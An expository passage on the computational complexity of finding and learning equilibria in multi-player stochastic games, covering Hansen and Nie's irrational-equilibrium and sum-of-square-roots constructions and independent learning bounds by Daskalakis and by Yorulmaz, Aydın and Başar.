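Jin and colleagues point out that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when players move simultaneously, even if the last round is known and strategies can depend on the round number, because a single round can already contain a hard one-shot game. The problem becomes easy only when players take turns and their strategies can depend on the round number.

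### Three players and irrational probabilities

With three players, solving for values alone no longer works. When the player who moves at a state mixes two actions, the same probability must produce the correct values for both other players. Eliminating that probability leaves an equation containing products of unknown values, and such equations can have irrational solutions.

Hansen and Nie construct three-player games in which this happens. In a simplified version, the players move in a fixed cycle with γ = 1/2, and each can either pass or stop the game. A player who stops receives 1, the player who moved just before receives 4, and the third player receives nothing.

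Passing is worth 4/2 = 2 if the next player stops. But if the next player passes and the one after that stops, the player who passed first gets nothing. No player can use a pure strategy in a stationary equilibrium. For example, if player 1 always stops, player 3 always passes, so player 2 stops, and then player 1 would rather pass. In the only stationary equilibrium, all three pass with the same probability x, which makes stopping and passing equally good:

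1 = 2(1−x) + x²/8.

The last term covers the case in which both other players pass and the first player faces the same choice again three rounds later. The solution between 0 and 1 is x = 8 − 2√14, or about 0.517. Every reward in the game is a whole number, but the equilibrium cannot be written exactly as a fraction. Finding an exact equilibrium is therefore not in PPAD, although finding an ε-equilibrium is.

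With four players, an exact equilibrium can reveal the answer to the sum-of-square-roots problem, which asks whether √a_1 + … + √a_n is at most t for given whole numbers a_1, …, a_n and t. The sum and t can be very close. For example, √3 + √20 + √23 exceeds 11 by only about 0.00002. When Hansen and Nie wrote, nobody knew a polynomial-time method that always computes enough digits to decide.

Hansen and Nie build one three-player game for each a_i. Its equilibrium probabilities contain √a_i, and so does the payoff that a fourth player receives from watching it. The fourth player chooses once between a fixed reward and a lottery over these games. With suitable odds, the lottery is worth more than the fixed reward exactly when the sum of the square roots is greater than t. A separate polynomial-time test checks whether the sum equals t. If it doesn't, the fourth player's choice in any exact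 stationary equilibrium shows whether the sum is greater than t.

### Players who learn separately

The results so far assume that the whole game is known. Learning a stationary equilibrium from experience is at least as hard as computing one, since a fast learning method could also be used for computation. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore let strategies depend on the round number. Their algorithm learns a coarse correlated equilibrium to within ε, measured from the start of the game, in a number of trial runs polynomial in the number of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/(1−γ). In a turn-based game, the result is also an ordinary ε-equilibrium.

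The bound grows with the tenth power of 1/(1−γ), so raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by almost ten million. The players also need a shared source of random numbers while they learn.

The method in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, September 2026) does not use shared random numbers. Each player learns alone and never sees the others' strategies or payoffs. The players practise on episodes of H rounds and update their strategies after each episode. Because a change in an early round affects which states the players reach later, strategies for early rounds change slowly and those for later rounds faster.

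After T episodes, the average error is at most proportional to T^(−3/(3H+1)). The result is a list of T strategy combinations, one from each episode. If someone draws one of them at random and the players follow it, no player can gain more than the error by deviating, even with a strategy that uses the whole history.

For a discounted game, Yorulmaz and colleagues cut play off once later costs no longer matter much. When γ is fixed, the necessary number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), so the number of episodes is quasipolynomial in 1/ε, though it can still be very large. For an error of 0.1, the cut-off comes after 6 rounds at γ = 0.5 and 51 at γ = 0.9. At those lengths, halving the error multiplies the number of episodes in the bound by about 80 at γ = 0.5 and by nearly three quadrillion at γ = 0.9.

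These figures assume that after each episode, every player learns the exact value of each of their actions in every state. If players see only the states they visit and their own actions and costs, the bound is still quasipolynomial, provided that play reaches each state with at least some fixed probability whenever every player occasionally tries every action.

Even when players alternate moves, these results don't give ordinary equilibria, because the random draw links the players' choices in different states. In the market-entry game, for example, the draw might pick "enter and share" half the time and "stay out and fight" the other half. Neither player gains by ignoring the draw, since player 2 never has to fight. But if the players chose independently with the same probabilities, player 1 would sometimes enter when player 2 fights, and player 2 would do better by always sharing.

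Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If End of the Line takes exponential time, then for every fixed γ, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such a list with only polynomially many entries and an error that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game, even if the algorithm is given the whole game. But the hard games come from one-shot games with simultaneous moves. The bound doesn't apply to turn-based games, where backward induction finds a list with a single entry in polynomial time. The bound therefore leaves open whether players who take turns could learn on their own in polynomial time.
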